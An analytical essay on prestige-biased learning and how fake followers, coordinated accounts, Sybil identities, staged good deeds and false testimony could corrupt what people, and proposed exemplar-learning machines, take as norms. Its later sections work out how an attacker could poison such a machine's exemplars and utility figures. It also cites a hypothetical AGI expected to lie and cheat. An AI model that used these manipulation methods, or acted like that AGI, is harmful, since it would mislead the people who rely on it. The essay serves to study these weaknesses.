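# Fake Prestige as an Attack on Systems That Learn Norms from Admired People

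## Copying admired people, and how the signs of admiration can be faked

People learn much of their behavior by copying others, and they choose whom to copy partly by noticing whom others admire. Researchers who study cultural evolution (how habits and ideas spread and change as people learn from one another) call this prestige-biased learning. It serves people well as long as the admiration is real. But anyone who can fake the signs of admiration can influence the people who rely on them, and might influence an AI system that learned its standards of conduct the same way.

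Suppose a newcomer joins an online forum for amateur astronomers and doesn't yet know its norms, such as whether to correct strangers in public or how patient to be with beginners. One member has forty thousand followers, where most have a few hundred, and every post he writes gets many approving replies. He often mocks beginners, so she concludes that serious people behave that way there, and within a month she is doing it too. She never finds out that he bought nearly all of his followers in an afternoon, or that the regulars find him tiresome.

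She has learned a norm, a shared standard of what one ought or ought not to do. A norm differs from a skill, such as grinding a telescope mirror, and from a fact, such as the distance to Andromeda. The member was her exemplar, the person whose conduct she took as a guide. Her reasoning made some sense, because in a small community where people know one another, a person whom everyone watches and defers to has usually done something to earn it.

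### Why people copy the admired

*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) gives the standard account of copying admired people. *The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) restates that account as three evolutionary steps.

According to the theory of prestige-biased learning, humans depend on techniques too elaborate for anyone to work out alone, so natural selection favoured learners who chose carefully whom to copy. But skill is hard to judge. *Prestige-biased social learning*, a review of the evidence by Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), gives the example of hunting large, widely scattered game. The size of the catch depends on much besides ability, so a learner would have to follow many hunts to tell a good hunter from a lucky one. A beginner also has a poor idea of what good technique looks like.

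Once learners can rank the people around them, even roughly, they start to compete for time with the best. For example, they help a great hunter with his projects, bring him gifts, praise him in public and defer to him in conversation. In return, they get to stay close and watch him.

Someone who arrives later can use these visible signs of respect to choose whom to learn from, without assessing anyone's hunting. She can start with the people the other learners are watching, listening to and imitating. Henrich and colleagues describe these cues as "inadvertent". The admirers are trying to get near a good hunter, not to inform anyone, which is a large part of why their behaviour is a useful guide.

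The pattern of deference also averages over many performances that other people have seen, which reduces the error in a learner's own judgement. *Acculturation and market integration are associated with greater trust among Tanzanian Maasai* quotes Henrich and McElreath on this point. The benefit holds only if the admirers have watched some performances, so forty thousand purchased followers who have watched none do not reduce the error.

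Prestige follows ability only loosely, even when nobody is faking it. Jiménez and Mesoudi report that among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, a man's reputation as a hunter predicted his aim with a bow, the strength of his pull and his knowledge of animal calls, but not his eyesight. A different study, of the Tsimane in the Bolivian Amazon, found no significant link between men's standing and their knowledge of medicinal plants, but its researchers had asked villagers to list "important" men, which confuses prestige with holding office. In Fiji, according to *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, villagers tended to learn from people they perceived as successful, who may not be the people who actually were. Experiments on whether people prefer to learn from prestigious people have given mixed results.

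### Prestige, dominance and the cues that learners use

In this literature, prestige is standing that others grant freely, out of admiration or respect, while dominance is standing that rests on force or the threat of it. The two can look alike, since people fall silent for both a revered teacher and a bully. But Henrich and colleagues cite research on university sports teams in which prestige and dominance formed separate, uncorrelated hierarchies. Only freely given deference helps a learner identify who is worth copying, because deference under threat indicates who is dangerous.

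Researchers also separate prestige from two other grounds for choosing whom to copy, and *Prestige-biased cultural learning* (Chudek, Heller and colleagues, 2012) defines all three. A learner with a skill bias judges competence directly, by watching the work. A learner with a success bias looks at accumulated symbols of success, which vary between societies and may be wealth, ornaments or bigger yams. A learner with a prestige bias prefers whoever gets more attention or willing deference from other learners. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of prestige. In the paper's experiments, the only difference between the "prestigious" adult and the other was that bystanders looked at her.

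Skill, success and prestige are hard to distinguish in practice. Cognition and Culture's *Do we bend it like Beckham?* considers someone who buys the razor that David Beckham advertises. The buyer may be trusting Beckham's supposed skill at choosing razors, or may be responding to his success, and calling either one "prestige" blurs the explanation. Defenders of the theory reply that the human mind makes no sharp distinction here. The distinction matters to a forger because each is faked differently. Faking skill takes a performance good enough to convince a knowledgeable observer, faking success takes at least some borrowed wealth, and faking prestige takes a supply of apparent admirers.

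Signs of prestige also differ in where the learner finds them. Jiménez and Mesoudi call a sign a first-order cue if it is found in the candidate, such as age, a confident manner, a job title, a suit or, among punks, a multicoloured mohawk. A second-order cue is found in how other people treat the candidate, for instance how much they look at, defer to or copy him. Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, point out that second-order cues can reinforce themselves. If learners choose the person whom most others imitate, each new imitator makes the next one more likely. Their argument concerns honest learners, but buying an account's first followers could start the same loop, and the account would eventually have real followers as well as purchased ones.

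### Why an outsider can manufacture second-order cues

Jiménez and Mesoudi take nearly the opposite view of which cues are vulnerable. They warn that some first-order cues, especially confidence, can be faked, and they call second-order cues "considerably more difficult to fake".

For face-to-face life this seems right. A man can put on a confident air by himself. To fake deference in a village he would need his neighbours to carry his canoe and bring him presents where everyone can see, and the onlookers would know each of those neighbours by name. (Not every first-order cue is cheap, either. Generosity is hard to fake because the faker has to give something away.)

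Learners are protected from faked admiration when deferring to someone requires some sacrifice and onlookers know who is deferring. A published popularity count removes both protections. Acerbi (2016), in *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, contrasts small-scale societies, where learners have to estimate popularity from scattered cues, with digital platforms, which count and display it. The count doesn't show who the followers are, what they gave up to follow or whether they know anything about the person's conduct, so it is an ambiguous sign of admiration even when every follower is real. Acerbi notes that on Twitter, links posted by users with more followers tended to spread further, but a follower count also measures how many people will see a link, so the result may have nothing to do with prestige.

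Software could already produce such numbers easily a decade ago. *The Rise of Social Botnets* (2016) describes an experiment with 1,000 automated Twitter accounts that followed, mentioned and retweeted one another on a schedule. By following each other, they easily raised their scores on two commercial measures of influence, Kred and Retweet Rank. The study also concludes that colluding accounts can fake an arbitrarily high rate of retweets "for any target user", who need not own the accounts or even know about them. Unlike a candidate's own bearing and dress, second-order cues can therefore be controlled by a stranger who runs the apparent onlookers for his own purposes. The experiment did not measure whether people copied the accounts it promoted.

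A fake esteem signal is a second-order cue produced by or for the person it favours, without the admiration it appears to show. Fake followers are accounts that exist to raise someone's follower count. In coordinated amplification, many accounts under common direction like, repost or praise the same target while appearing independent. Purchased reviews are ratings or testimonials that a seller has paid for but that readers take to be customers' unpaid opinions. Manufactured authority is broader and covers unearned marks of standing, such as invented awards, credentials or citations. A title alone counts as a first-order cue, but it implies that some institution granted it. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019) reports that the companies that sell fake followers also sell likes, comments, retweets and custom-made personas.

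### Three steps, and three ways to corrupt them

A follower count can change how the newcomer on the astronomy forum behaves only if she takes three steps. First, she chooses someone to learn from, based on signs that others admire him. Next, she infers his norm from what he does, says and approves of. Finally, she adopts that norm as her own. An attacker can interfere at more than one of these steps.

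An attacker can spread a norm by inflating the following of a real person who already holds it. Any large community has such a person, so the attacker only needs to find them and make them look more admired than they are. That person may be sincere, and may believe they earned their sudden popularity.

An attacker can invent an exemplar, with a name, a history and a crowd of admirers. *People are Strange when you're a Stranger* (2014) reports a social experiment in which an automated account with no special qualities became surprisingly popular on a social network just by repeating a simple routine called "social probing". When the account later sent people suggestions about whom to befriend, those more aware of its presence were more inclined to accept. The experiment shows that an invented figure can gain an audience and some influence, but it did not test whether such a figure can teach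 people norms.

An attacker can also misreport what a truly admired person approves of, using a forged quotation, a doctored screenshot or a slanted summary. The admirers are real and the learner has chosen a sensible person to copy, but she infers the wrong norm because the evidence is false. Removing fake accounts doesn't prevent this. She would have to check the person's own words, which is rarely easy when she knows of them only secondhand.

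An attacker doesn't need to fake anything at the adoption step, when learners decide whether to copy someone they admire, but learners can also resist at this step. Acerbi doubts that admired people influence others automatically. He suggests that celebrities might sway minor choices, such as a haircut or a brand of coffee, and matter much less when more is at stake, though he leaves this for others to test. If he is right, an admired person paid by an attacker would find it easier to spread a sneering tone than to persuade people to make a real sacrifice.

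### Why norms are harder to check than skills

A fisherman who copies a bad technique from a fraud catches nothing. He may blame the weather for a few days, but repeated failure gives him reason to doubt the technique. A forum newcomer who copies a fraud's mockery of beginners gets no such feedback, because the harm falls on other people. Some of them leave without saying anything, and months may pass before anyone notices that the forum has stopped growing.

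Chudek and colleagues observe that some fungi really are safer to eat than others, whereas the right word for a mushroom depends only on what other people call it. Many norms also depend on other people. Taking off one's shoes at the door is correct largely because the people inside expect it, so a learner who wants to check her understanding has to consult other people's approval and disapproval. Someone who forges signals of esteem has tampered with that evidence, so the learner ends up checking forged signals against other forged signals.

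Norms are more exposed to fake prestige than skills are, but only by degree. A community that enforces its norms gives quick feedback. If the forum's regulars had told the newcomer off on her first day, the bought followers would have had little effect. Some skills also take a long time to show results, and success is hard to see in the use of medicinal plants, for example. The claim that norms are more exposed is also inferred from the theory. Chudek and colleagues tested children on tools, food, drink and words. On words, the most norm-like of the four, the small group of children showed no preference for the adult whom bystanders had watched.

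The theory does explain how people can pick up a norm without looking for one. Because learners can't tell which of an admired person's habits cause his success, Henrich and colleagues expect them to copy habits in "bundles". In their example, a girl who wants to become a great hunter studies the best one she knows. He sets out early, eats a lot of carrots, says a short prayer before he shoots, rubs charcoal on his face and adds a third feather to his arrows, and she copies most or all of this. On this view, people can pass on their morals even if they are admired for something else, so an attacker could build up someone's name in photography or programming and learners would copy that person's norms too. It is uncertain how far this effect extends. Jiménez and Mesoudi found only one experiment on whether prestige carries over from one domain to another, and in it children followed the prestigious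 adult only in the domain where they had seen others watching her.

Fake prestige can mislead learners whether or not they want to be admired. In Henrich and Gil-White's account, people defer in order to learn, and the latecomer who decides whom to copy by watching whom others defer to may have no wish to be admired herself. Someone else might copy the forum's star because he wants the same admiration. The purchased followers would mislead both of them, but only he would lose his reason to continue if the admiration stopped. This difference matters for AI because some designs would make approval itself rewarding to the machine.

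## Formal models of when popularity is worth trusting

A newcomer who can't yet judge people's conduct may still see how many followers they have. How much she can infer from that number depends on how common large followings are among people worth copying, compared with everyone else. A calculation with made-up figures shows how buying followers changes that comparison.

Suppose a newcomer to a community is choosing whom to imitate from 200 candidates, half of them good exemplars and half bad. If 80% of the good candidates and 20% of the bad ones have large followings, then 80 good and 20 bad candidates are popular. A newcomer who picks at random from these 100 has an 80% chance of choosing a good exemplar, compared with 50% if she ignores popularity.

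Now a fraction f of the 80 bad candidates without a large following buy one. The share of bad candidates with a large following rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.8f, and by Bayes' rule the chance that a popular candidate is good becomes 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.8f).

| Share of unpopular bad candidates who buy a following (f) | Chance that a popular candidate is good | Chance that an unpopular candidate is good |
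|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 44% | 100% |

At f = 0.75, equal numbers of good and bad candidates are popular, so the newcomer does no better by copying a popular candidate than by choosing at random. Above that, popular candidates are more likely to be bad than good. If every bad candidate has bought a following, the only people without one are 20 good exemplars, and a newcomer who knew this could pick a good exemplar by copying someone unpopular. A newcomer who still believed in the old 80% would pick a bad exemplar more than half the time.

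The turning point depends on how good the cue was to begin with, not on how many good exemplars there are. If 60% of good candidates and 40% of bad ones had large followings, the cue would become worthless once a third of the unpopular bad candidates had bought large followings too. This weaker cue may be more realistic, since prestige is only loosely related to ability even when nobody is faking it.

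These percentages apply to a learner who picks at random among popular people. If one bad candidate buys a following, the chance that a popular candidate is good falls only from 80% to 79%. But if he buys enough followers to pass the leader, everyone who copies only the top-ranked person now copies him. His cost depends on how far he trails the leader, not on how reliable popularity is across the other 199 candidates. Because the learners who copy him all make the same mistake, their errors don't cancel out.

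### When one learner's choice becomes the next learner's cue

Real followings grow partly because people can see them. Nakata and colleagues simulated this process in what they describe as the first model of prestige bias to use second-order cues. Their simulation has 100 people, each carrying one of two traits, neither better than the other. At each of 1,000 steps, everyone picks a person to copy and takes on that person's trait. Occasionally, a trait flips at random (a "mutation").

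The chance of picking a given person is her prestige raised to the power ξ, divided by the sum of the same quantity for everyone. ξ sets the strength of the bias. At ξ = 0 people choose at random, and at ξ = 1 they choose in proportion to prestige. With a large enough ξ, they would almost always copy the top-ranked person, but the simulations stopped at 1.

In the version with first-order cues, ten people have a fixed prestige of 10 and the other ninety have a fixed prestige of 1. In the version with second-order cues, everyone starts at 1, and from then on a person's prestige is the number of times others have picked her. A few early chance choices can therefore start the self-reinforcing loop.

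When mutations were rare, one trait took over in both versions, and the other occasionally replaced it. When mutations were twenty times as common, neither trait stayed dominant in the first-order version. In the second-order version, one trait still took over temporarily, and at ξ = 1 more than 80% of the population sometimes switched in a single step. Nakata and colleagues attribute the difference to unequal prestige. Ten equally prestigious people dilute one another's influence, but when one very prestigious person changes, almost everybody can follow. They add that fixed but very unequal prestige would probably have a similar effect.

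The model contains no fakes, but we can use its rules to estimate roughly what a fake would achieve. In the first-order version with ξ = 1, an ordinary person who acquires the trappings of prestige joins ten others who have them, and each learner copies him with a chance of about 5%. That chance stays the same as long as he keeps the trappings. In the second-order version, suppose a promoter adds twenty fake choices to one person's starting prestige. He then holds 21 of the 120 points, so on average 17 or 18 of the 100 real people copy him at the next step. The promoter could then stop maintaining the fakes, because real imitators would provide the cue. With a weaker bias of ξ = 0.4, the same twenty fake choices would attract only about three people, so how much an attacker gains depends heavily on how strongly people follow those who are already influential.

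Nakata and colleagues consider it unrealistic that prestige in the second-order version became so concentrated that almost everyone kept choosing the same person. The traits also have no consequences for the people who carry them. Nakata and colleagues compare the rapid turnover to trends on social networks, where people can easily change a behaviour that matters little to them. The model is therefore better evidence about a forum's tone or slang than about norms that require a sacrifice.

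### What happens if someone buys the leader's place

Henrich and colleagues modelled a norm that requires people to make a sacrifice by contributing to a joint effort, such as a turtle hunt. They wanted to know whether prestige alone could spread cooperation, so they left out punishment, reputation and repeated interactions.

In the model, each person learns in childhood to cooperate or defect by copying someone from the previous generation, and people who did well are more likely to be copied. Followers then form groups of size n, each under a single prestigious leader, who acts first. Cooperating has a cost c to the cooperator and produces a benefit b, which the whole group shares equally, so the cooperator gets back only b/n. Each follower copies the leader with probability p and otherwise does what she learned as a child. In the basic version, a follower who copies the leader keeps the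 new habit and can pass it on to the next generation.

Cooperation can spread under these rules because followers of the same leader become alike, so cooperators are often grouped with other cooperators. If each follower copies the leader with probability p, the resemblance between followers in large groups is close to p², the chance that two followers have both copied the leader. This resemblance has the same effect as relatedness in families. Followers who copy the leader half the time are as alike as half-siblings, and those who copy a little over 70% of the time are as alike as full siblings. But cooperation can't spread in large groups if followers only go along for the moment, out of politeness or fear, and don't keep the habit.

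Followers copy a leader's defection as readily as his cooperation. Henrich and colleagues don't consider a leader whose standing someone has bought, so what follows is an inference from their rules. Suppose 80% of followers learned as children to cooperate, and p, which measures how readily people copy a leader, is 0.7. Under a leader who cooperates, 94% of followers cooperate. Under one who defects, 24% do. In the model, leaders pick up their habits in childhood by the same process as everyone else, so on average they are as cooperative as the population. A buyer who promotes people because they defect would make leaders less cooperative than that, and p would not reflect the change because it doesn't measure whether a leader deserves to be copied.

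Like the forum newcomer, a follower couldn't tell from her own results that she was copying the wrong person, because when she copies a defecting leader she keeps what she would have contributed. The only correction in the model comes a generation later, if children copy the more prosperous members of groups that had better leaders.

A related result suggests that people might have little inborn defence against fake prestige. Henrich and colleagues found that once cooperation is common, natural selection would not favour individuals who copy leaders less, because these sceptics already cooperate and gain nothing by ignoring the leader. If scepticism reduced fitness even slightly, selection would work against it. In a population used to honest leaders, selection would therefore not favour suspicion of leaders whose prestige is bought, though this inference too goes beyond the paper's claims.

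The model also explains why genuine leaders might behave well. A leader shares in whatever his followers produce, so he benefits if his example makes them generous. In groups of more than about fifty, selection favours genes that make leaders more cooperative whenever b times p exceeds the leader's net cost, provided the genes affect only leaders. A figurehead whose income comes from an outside promoter doesn't depend on that share, so he lacks this reason to behave well.

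All of this assumes that each group has one leader and no alternative. The paper lists competition between aspiring leaders and the punishment of defectors among its model's most important omissions, and either might limit the damage a bought leader could do.

Henrich and colleagues also describe an experiment that comes close to testing the model with unearned prestige. After a trivia contest, some players received gold stars, ribbons and applause, apparently for their scores but in fact for an arbitrary feature of what they had written on their forms. Pairs of one starred and one unstarred player then took turns choosing whether to cooperate or defect. The second player copied the first 45% of the time when the starred player moved first, and 30% of the time when the unstarred player did. The experiment concerned cooperation, which is closer to a norm than a product choice is. But the second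 movers also differed between the two cases, so part of the gap may come from starred players being less willing to copy anyone.

### A market in fake followers

None of these models includes a person who decides whether faking is worth the money. *Economics of Social Media Fake Accounts* (Huang and Liu, 2024) models that decision for influencers, who earn money by advertising to their followers. The model concerns the quality of an influencer's content, not norms, but it shows how everyone involved would respond to fakes if they acted in their own interest.

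The players are a platform, an influencer, an advertiser and a large number of consumers. The influencer knows whether her content is of high or low quality. Some consumers are informed and know this too, which Huang and Liu interpret as social media literacy. The platform first decides how hard to fight fake accounts. Greater effort makes fakes more expensive but also inconveniences real users, for instance by making them prove more often that they are human. Informed consumers then decide whether to follow the influencer, while she decides how many fake accounts to buy. Uninformed consumers see the resulting follower count and make their own decisions. Finally, the advertiser pays, and the influencer and the platform each take a share.

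An example with simple, invented figures shows why a low-quality influencer would buy fake followers. Let high quality be 20, low quality 5 and the cost of following someone 1. Consumers care about quality to different degrees, and under the model's rule 95% would follow an influencer they knew to be high-quality, while 80% would follow one they knew to be low-quality. If a fifth of consumers are informed, the high-quality influencer starts with 19 real followers per 100 consumers and the low-quality one with 16. If the low-quality influencer buys three fake followers per 100 consumers, the two counts match. Uninformed consumers can then no longer tell the two apart, so they assume average quality. If both kinds of influencer are equally common, 92% of the uninformed follow her, compared with 80% if they knew her quality was low. The three fake followers therefore gain her nearly ten real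 ones.

Huang and Liu find three equilibria, depending on the price of fake followers. When fakes are cheap, the low-quality influencer buys just enough to match the high-quality one, as in the example, and consumers can't tell them apart by follower count. This is a pooling equilibrium. At higher prices, only the high-quality influencer buys fakes. She starts with more real followers, so she can reach a total that would cost her imitator more to match than it was worth, and consumers can tell them apart. Huang and Liu call this costly separation. At still higher prices, the low-quality influencer can't afford to match even the other's real follower count, so neither buys any.

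Consumers in the model know that sellers can inflate the count, so when fakes make it worthless, they go back to what they would have believed without it (the 50% row of the table above). They therefore never reach 44%. People who take follower counts at face value could fare worse than the model predicts.

A platform that cares only about profit earns the most by doing nothing about fakes. In the example, 92% of uninformed consumers follow an influencer when they can't tell good from poor. If they could tell, 95% would follow the good influencer and 80% the poor one, an average of 87.5%. The platform therefore gets more followers and advertising revenue when consumers can't tell the difference, while enforcement costs money and drives away some real users. Even when fakes are too expensive for poor influencers to pass as good ones, such a platform spends nothing on enforcement, because good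 influencers pay to set themselves apart. A platform that also values its users' welfare may act against fakes, but generally no more than users would want and sometimes less.

Educating more consumers doesn't always make consumers better off. If the informed share in the example doubles to 40%, the gap between the two influencers' early followings also doubles, and the poor one buys six fakes per 100 consumers instead of three. The remaining uninformed consumers are as confused as before, but consumers as a group gain because fewer of them are uninformed. With enough informed people, pooling breaks down. In one of Huang and Liu's numerical cases, this happens when a little over 35% are informed. After that, if the platform is making no effort, further education reduces the number of fakes but leaves consumers no better off, because the uninformed can already tell good influencers from poor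 ones. If the platform is making an effort, education lets it do less, which inconveniences users less.

Enforcement can also increase the number of fake accounts, because the added inconvenience drives away more of a poor influencer's real followers than a good one's, so she has more to replace with fakes. Huang and Liu conclude that platforms should measure success by whether people can distinguish good influencers from bad ones, not by the number of fake accounts.

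According to the paper, its findings may not carry over to politically motivated fakes. An influencer stops buying fakes when they cost more than the advertising they bring in. In the model, the price that deters her rises in proportion to what a follower is worth to her, so someone promoting a norm who valued each follower ten times as highly would keep buying until the price was about ten times as high. Whether the prices researchers have measured would deter a buyer therefore depends on his motive as well as his budget.

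### Signs that are expensive to fake

The high-quality influencer's purchases work as a costly signal. Such a signal separates good candidates from bad ones when it costs a good candidate less than she gains by being recognised, and a bad candidate more than he would gain by passing for good. High cost alone isn't enough, because if fake followers had the same price for everyone and nobody had a head start in real ones, a rich bad candidate could always outspend a poor good one.

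In 2009, Joseph Henrich proposed the related idea of credibility-enhancing displays, which are acts that would burden or endanger someone who did not hold the belief he professes. If a man says the ice on a lake is safe, walking across it is better evidence that he believes it than his word alone. In the astronomy forum, a member who says that everyone should be patient with beginners, and who spends his Saturday evenings answering their questions, probably means it.

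A learner who waits for such displays is harder to mislead with paid admirers, because she judges the exemplar by his conduct rather than his audience. But the test is much stricter for some norms than for others. Helping beginners takes up a Saturday evening, while mocking them takes a few seconds, whether the mocker is sincere or paid. Insisting on such displays would therefore protect learners mainly against people who preach demanding norms without following them. An attacker can also pay someone to perform the display, which then shows only that the performer had some reason to act. Henrich and colleagues note that their leader model omits these displays, so it gives no estimate of how much they would protect followers.

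### Reputation scores when false identities are free

A community could instead try to compute reputation in a way that fake admirers can't influence. Computer scientists have studied this problem for networks in which one party can pose as many people by running false accounts, called Sybil identities. The central result of *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) is that no symmetric measure of reputation can resist Sybil identities. A measure is symmetric if relabelling the accounts leaves the scores unchanged (Traupman, *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*). A follower count is symmetric, and so is any more elaborate score that depends only on who follows whom and gives no account special treatment.

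These measures fail because an attacker can duplicate the whole network. The attacker creates a fake twin for every account and makes the twins follow one another exactly as the originals do. The most admired person's twin then has the same pattern of followers, and of followers' followers, as the original. Only the names differ, so a symmetric measure has to give both the same score, and the attacker controls an account that nobody outranks.

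The argument assumes that false accounts take no resources to create, that the attacker can link them however he likes, and that the measure uses only the links. A community can make the first assumption false by making accounts harder to create. Traupman mentions requiring computation or CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software) to stop someone from registering hundreds of accounts automatically. But these requirements mustn't discourage legitimate users, which is the same trade-off that Huang and Liu's platform faces.

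The alternative is to give up symmetry and start from particular accounts that someone already trusts. Suppose the newcomer knows three members of the forum personally. Each account can pass on only a limited amount of trust, and a stranger's score is the most trust that can flow to him from her three friends. Ten thousand false accounts may praise him, but trust can reach him and them only through links from real people. If there are two of these links and each carries one unit, his score can't exceed two, however many false accounts are added. Traupman cites a scheme by Feldman and colleagues that uses this idea, which mathematicians call maximum flow.

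The protection holds only if the starting accounts are honest, trust is limited along every link, and the attacker can't get many real people to follow his accounts. It limits the attacker's score but not necessarily his rank. If some of the trust that reaches a rival passes through the attacker's account, he can withdraw his endorsement and outrank her without gaining any trust. This matters to learners who copy only the top-ranked person.

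According to *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Cheng and Friedman's positive result covers only certain asymmetric measures. The paper proposes a further set of requirements for resistance. It also finds that an earlier proof that some attacks are unavoidable for measures with three particular properties no longer holds under a stricter definition of what the attacker gains. Whether a measure is "Sybil-proof" therefore depends on how a successful attack is defined. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse conjecture, but have not proved, that no reputation scheme can combine resistance to Sybil identities, the ability to score every kind of contribution, and independence from a trusted party.

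Even a scheme that worked perfectly would guarantee only that false accounts don't help an attacker. Real members might still sincerely admire a bully. Someone also has to choose the trusted starting accounts, and that person has considerable influence over the norms a learner picks up, because trust flows mostly to people whom those accounts follow. The forum's newcomer can't easily choose them herself, since she arrived without knowing anyone. The platform could choose for her, but according to Huang and Liu's analysis, it may earn more if she can't tell good members from bad. If the learner is a machine, its developer would probably choose. In each case, an attacker could target the trusted accounts, since an endorsement from one of them could help him more than ten thousand from false accounts.

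## Proposals for machines that learn norms from admired people

A developer who wanted a machine to learn norms from admirable people would first have to define admiration, and that definition would largely determine what an attacker has to fake. Some researchers start from moral philosophy and treat admiration as a judgement about what a person has done. Another starts from neuroscience and the pleasure people take in the approval of those they admire. This work has not gone beyond theory and a small simulation, and it does not describe today's language models, which developers train largely on human-written text.

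### Learning what honesty is by pointing at honest people

Virtue ethics is a family of moral theories in which the best action is the one a virtuous person would take. This leaves open who is virtuous, a question the philosopher Linda Zagzebski answered in 2010 with exemplarist virtue theory. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) summarises her theory and translates it into logic that a computer can use.

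The theory borrows an idea from the philosophy of language. People use the word "water" correctly without knowing any chemistry, because they know which stuff it refers to. Zagzebski treats moral words the same way. People understand "honesty" by pointing at honest people, whom they identify through admiration. They then study those people, much as a scientist would study a sample, to learn their traits. What they learn can change their view of those people.

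The comparison with water also suggests how a fake could distort later judgments. Someone who learned the word "water" from a jar of gin would misidentify the contents of other jars too. Someone who learned "honesty" with a fraud as the example would likewise have a bad standard for judging everyone else, including the next fraud. Further study could correct the mistake, but only if the later evidence is real.

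Like Zagzebski, other philosophers give exemplars a central place. Govindarajulu and colleagues cite Shannon Vallor, who finds that exemplary people guide learners in Confucian, Aristotelian and Buddhist ethics. They also cite Julia Annas, who says learners start by obeying instruction without reflection and end with their own understanding. A false exemplar would presumably do most harm at the start, before the learner can judge for herself. The machine that Govindarajulu and colleagues describe stays at this early stage because it only copies.

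### What the machine admires

The paper defines admiration as a condition that a program can check. One agent admires another for an act if the first agent is pleased and believes that the two are different agents, that the other agent performed the act, that the act is in the past, and that the act's total utility is positive. A belief here is a statement that the program has recorded for that agent. The theory takes being pleased as an input and does not define it.

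Utility is a number for how good a state of affairs is. To score an act, the program adds up the value of every state that the act starts and subtracts the value of every state that it ends, at each moment up to some horizon. If μ(f, y) is the value of state f at time y, and H is the horizon, then the utility of an act e at time t is:

ν(e, t) = the sum, from y = t + 1 to H, of [μ(f, y) for all states f that e starts − μ(f, y) for all states f that e ends]

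The astronomy forum can serve as an example, with made-up values and a horizon of three days. One member spends an evening explaining to a beginner how to find Saturn. This starts a state worth 2 a day (the beginner can find Saturn) and ends one worth 1 on a single day (the member has a free evening), so the act scores (2 × 3) − 1 = 5. Another member mocks the beginner. This starts a state worth −1 a day (the beginner feels humiliated) and ends one worth 2 a day (the beginner is willing to ask questions), so the act scores (−1 × 3) − (2 × 3) = −9. The program can admire the helper but not the mocker, regardless of how many followers either has.

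Once a learner has admired someone n times, that person becomes its exemplar. The learner then looks for the exemplar's traits, each of which pairs a kind of situation with a kind of act that the exemplar has performed in at least m such situations. If the exemplar tells the truth when talking with Jack and again with Jill, the program generalises to "when talking with anyone, tell the truth", and the learner then does the same. Govindarajulu and colleagues chose this method because people seem to learn virtues from one or a few examples, while most successful machine learning needs a great many.

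In their simulation, a seller has one new item and one old item and describes both accurately. An observer watches, learns a form of honesty, and answers accurately when asked about another item. The program took 3.6 seconds to work this out. But the researchers stipulated that the observer regarded the seller as an exemplar, so the simulation tests how a machine copies a trait but not how it chooses whom to copy. The honesty the observer learned is also conditional, roughly "say what you believe if saying it has positive utility".

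### Where fake admirers could get in

A fake following can't directly make this machine admire someone, because the machine admires acts, not reputations. Praise wouldn't help much either. Under one of the logic's rules, an agent that hears a claim comes to believe that the speaker believes it. If ten thousand false accounts reported that a man had rescued a child, the machine would conclude only that ten thousand accounts believed he had. To admire him, it would also need a rule for accepting what others say. A practical machine would probably have such a rule, since it could observe very few good deeds itself, and the rule would make it vulnerable to false witnesses.

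An attacker could also stage the deeds, using false accounts to pose as people his candidate helps rather than as admirers. A false account asks a beginner's question, the candidate answers it kindly, and the false account thanks him. After n such exchanges, the system counts him as an exemplar.

Once the machine treats the candidate as an exemplar, the attacker's job gets easier. The machine learns any trait it believes an exemplar has, whether or not the trait is good. If the candidate now sneers a few times at people with cheap telescopes, the machine learns to sneer too, even though every sneer would fail the test for admiration. Henrich and colleagues expect people to copy habits in bundles like this, and the definitions imply that the machine will do the same. The definitions also have no rule that lets later bad acts cancel earlier good ones, although in Zagzebski's theory people can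 lose their status as exemplars, and contempt has a role alongside admiration.

*One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018), an earlier version of the work by the same three researchers, set stricter tests. A trait had to appear in a large fraction of the situations in which the exemplar had alternatives, so a few staged scenes might not be enough to fake one. An admirable act also could not start any bad states. That test would catch a good deed with a harmful side effect, but it would also disqualify many sacrifices, such as a rescue in which the rescuer broke his arm. Sacrifices are often the hardest acts to fake, so the test excludes some of the best evidence about a person.

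The machine may be most vulnerable through its utilities. In the earlier version, the value of a state is the sum of its value to every agent, and the machine either acquires these figures itself or gets them from its designers. Suppose it acquires them by asking, and 1,000 fake accounts each claim to gain 0.01 a day from a beginner's humiliation. The daily value of that state rises from −1 to 9, and the mocker's score rises from −9 to 21. Mockery would then pass even the stricter test. The later paper no longer calculates the values by adding up each agent's gains, but it leaves what they are and where they come from to future research.

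Relying on utilities also weakens the claim that the machine learns its morality from exemplars. Govindarajulu and colleagues object to Thomas Hurka's rival theory of virtue partly because nobody has shown that it differs from theories based on good and bad states of affairs. But their own machine needs utilities that specify which states are good before it can admire anyone, so whoever supplies them determines much of what it will admire.

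The number of admirers matters only in two definitions near the end of the paper. An n-virtuous person is someone whom at least n agents regard as an exemplar, and an n-virtue is a trait that at least n virtuous agents possess. The learning rule uses neither definition. If a developer used them to choose exemplars, false accounts could easily be chosen, because n is a fixed number and not a share of the population. If n + 1 accounts all claimed to regard one another as exemplars, every account would be n-virtuous, and any trait they shared would be an n-virtue. The paper doesn't discuss counterfeit prestige, staged acts or false witnesses.

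### Approval as a reward

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes (2026), who works on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend (AI alignment), asks what would happen if programmers gave a machine something like human social instincts. The machine is a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that learns by algorithms similar to those of the human brain. It would come to favour whatever had been rewarded by a piece of its code called the reward function. Unless its programmers choose that function well, Byrnes expects it to lie and cheat with no regard for people.

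Byrnes uses the term Approval Reward for a drive that he thinks people are born with, which makes it rewarding to think that a friend or idol feels good when thinking about you. He distinguishes it from Sympathy Reward, which makes it rewarding to think that a friend feels good for any reason. A powerful machine with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would counteract this, because in people it leads to pride, respect for others' preferences and a wish to live by social norms.

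A learner with this drive adopts a norm partly because doing so feels good. An attacker can therefore influence her by making someone else look admired, as before, or by showing approval himself.

### The imagined judge

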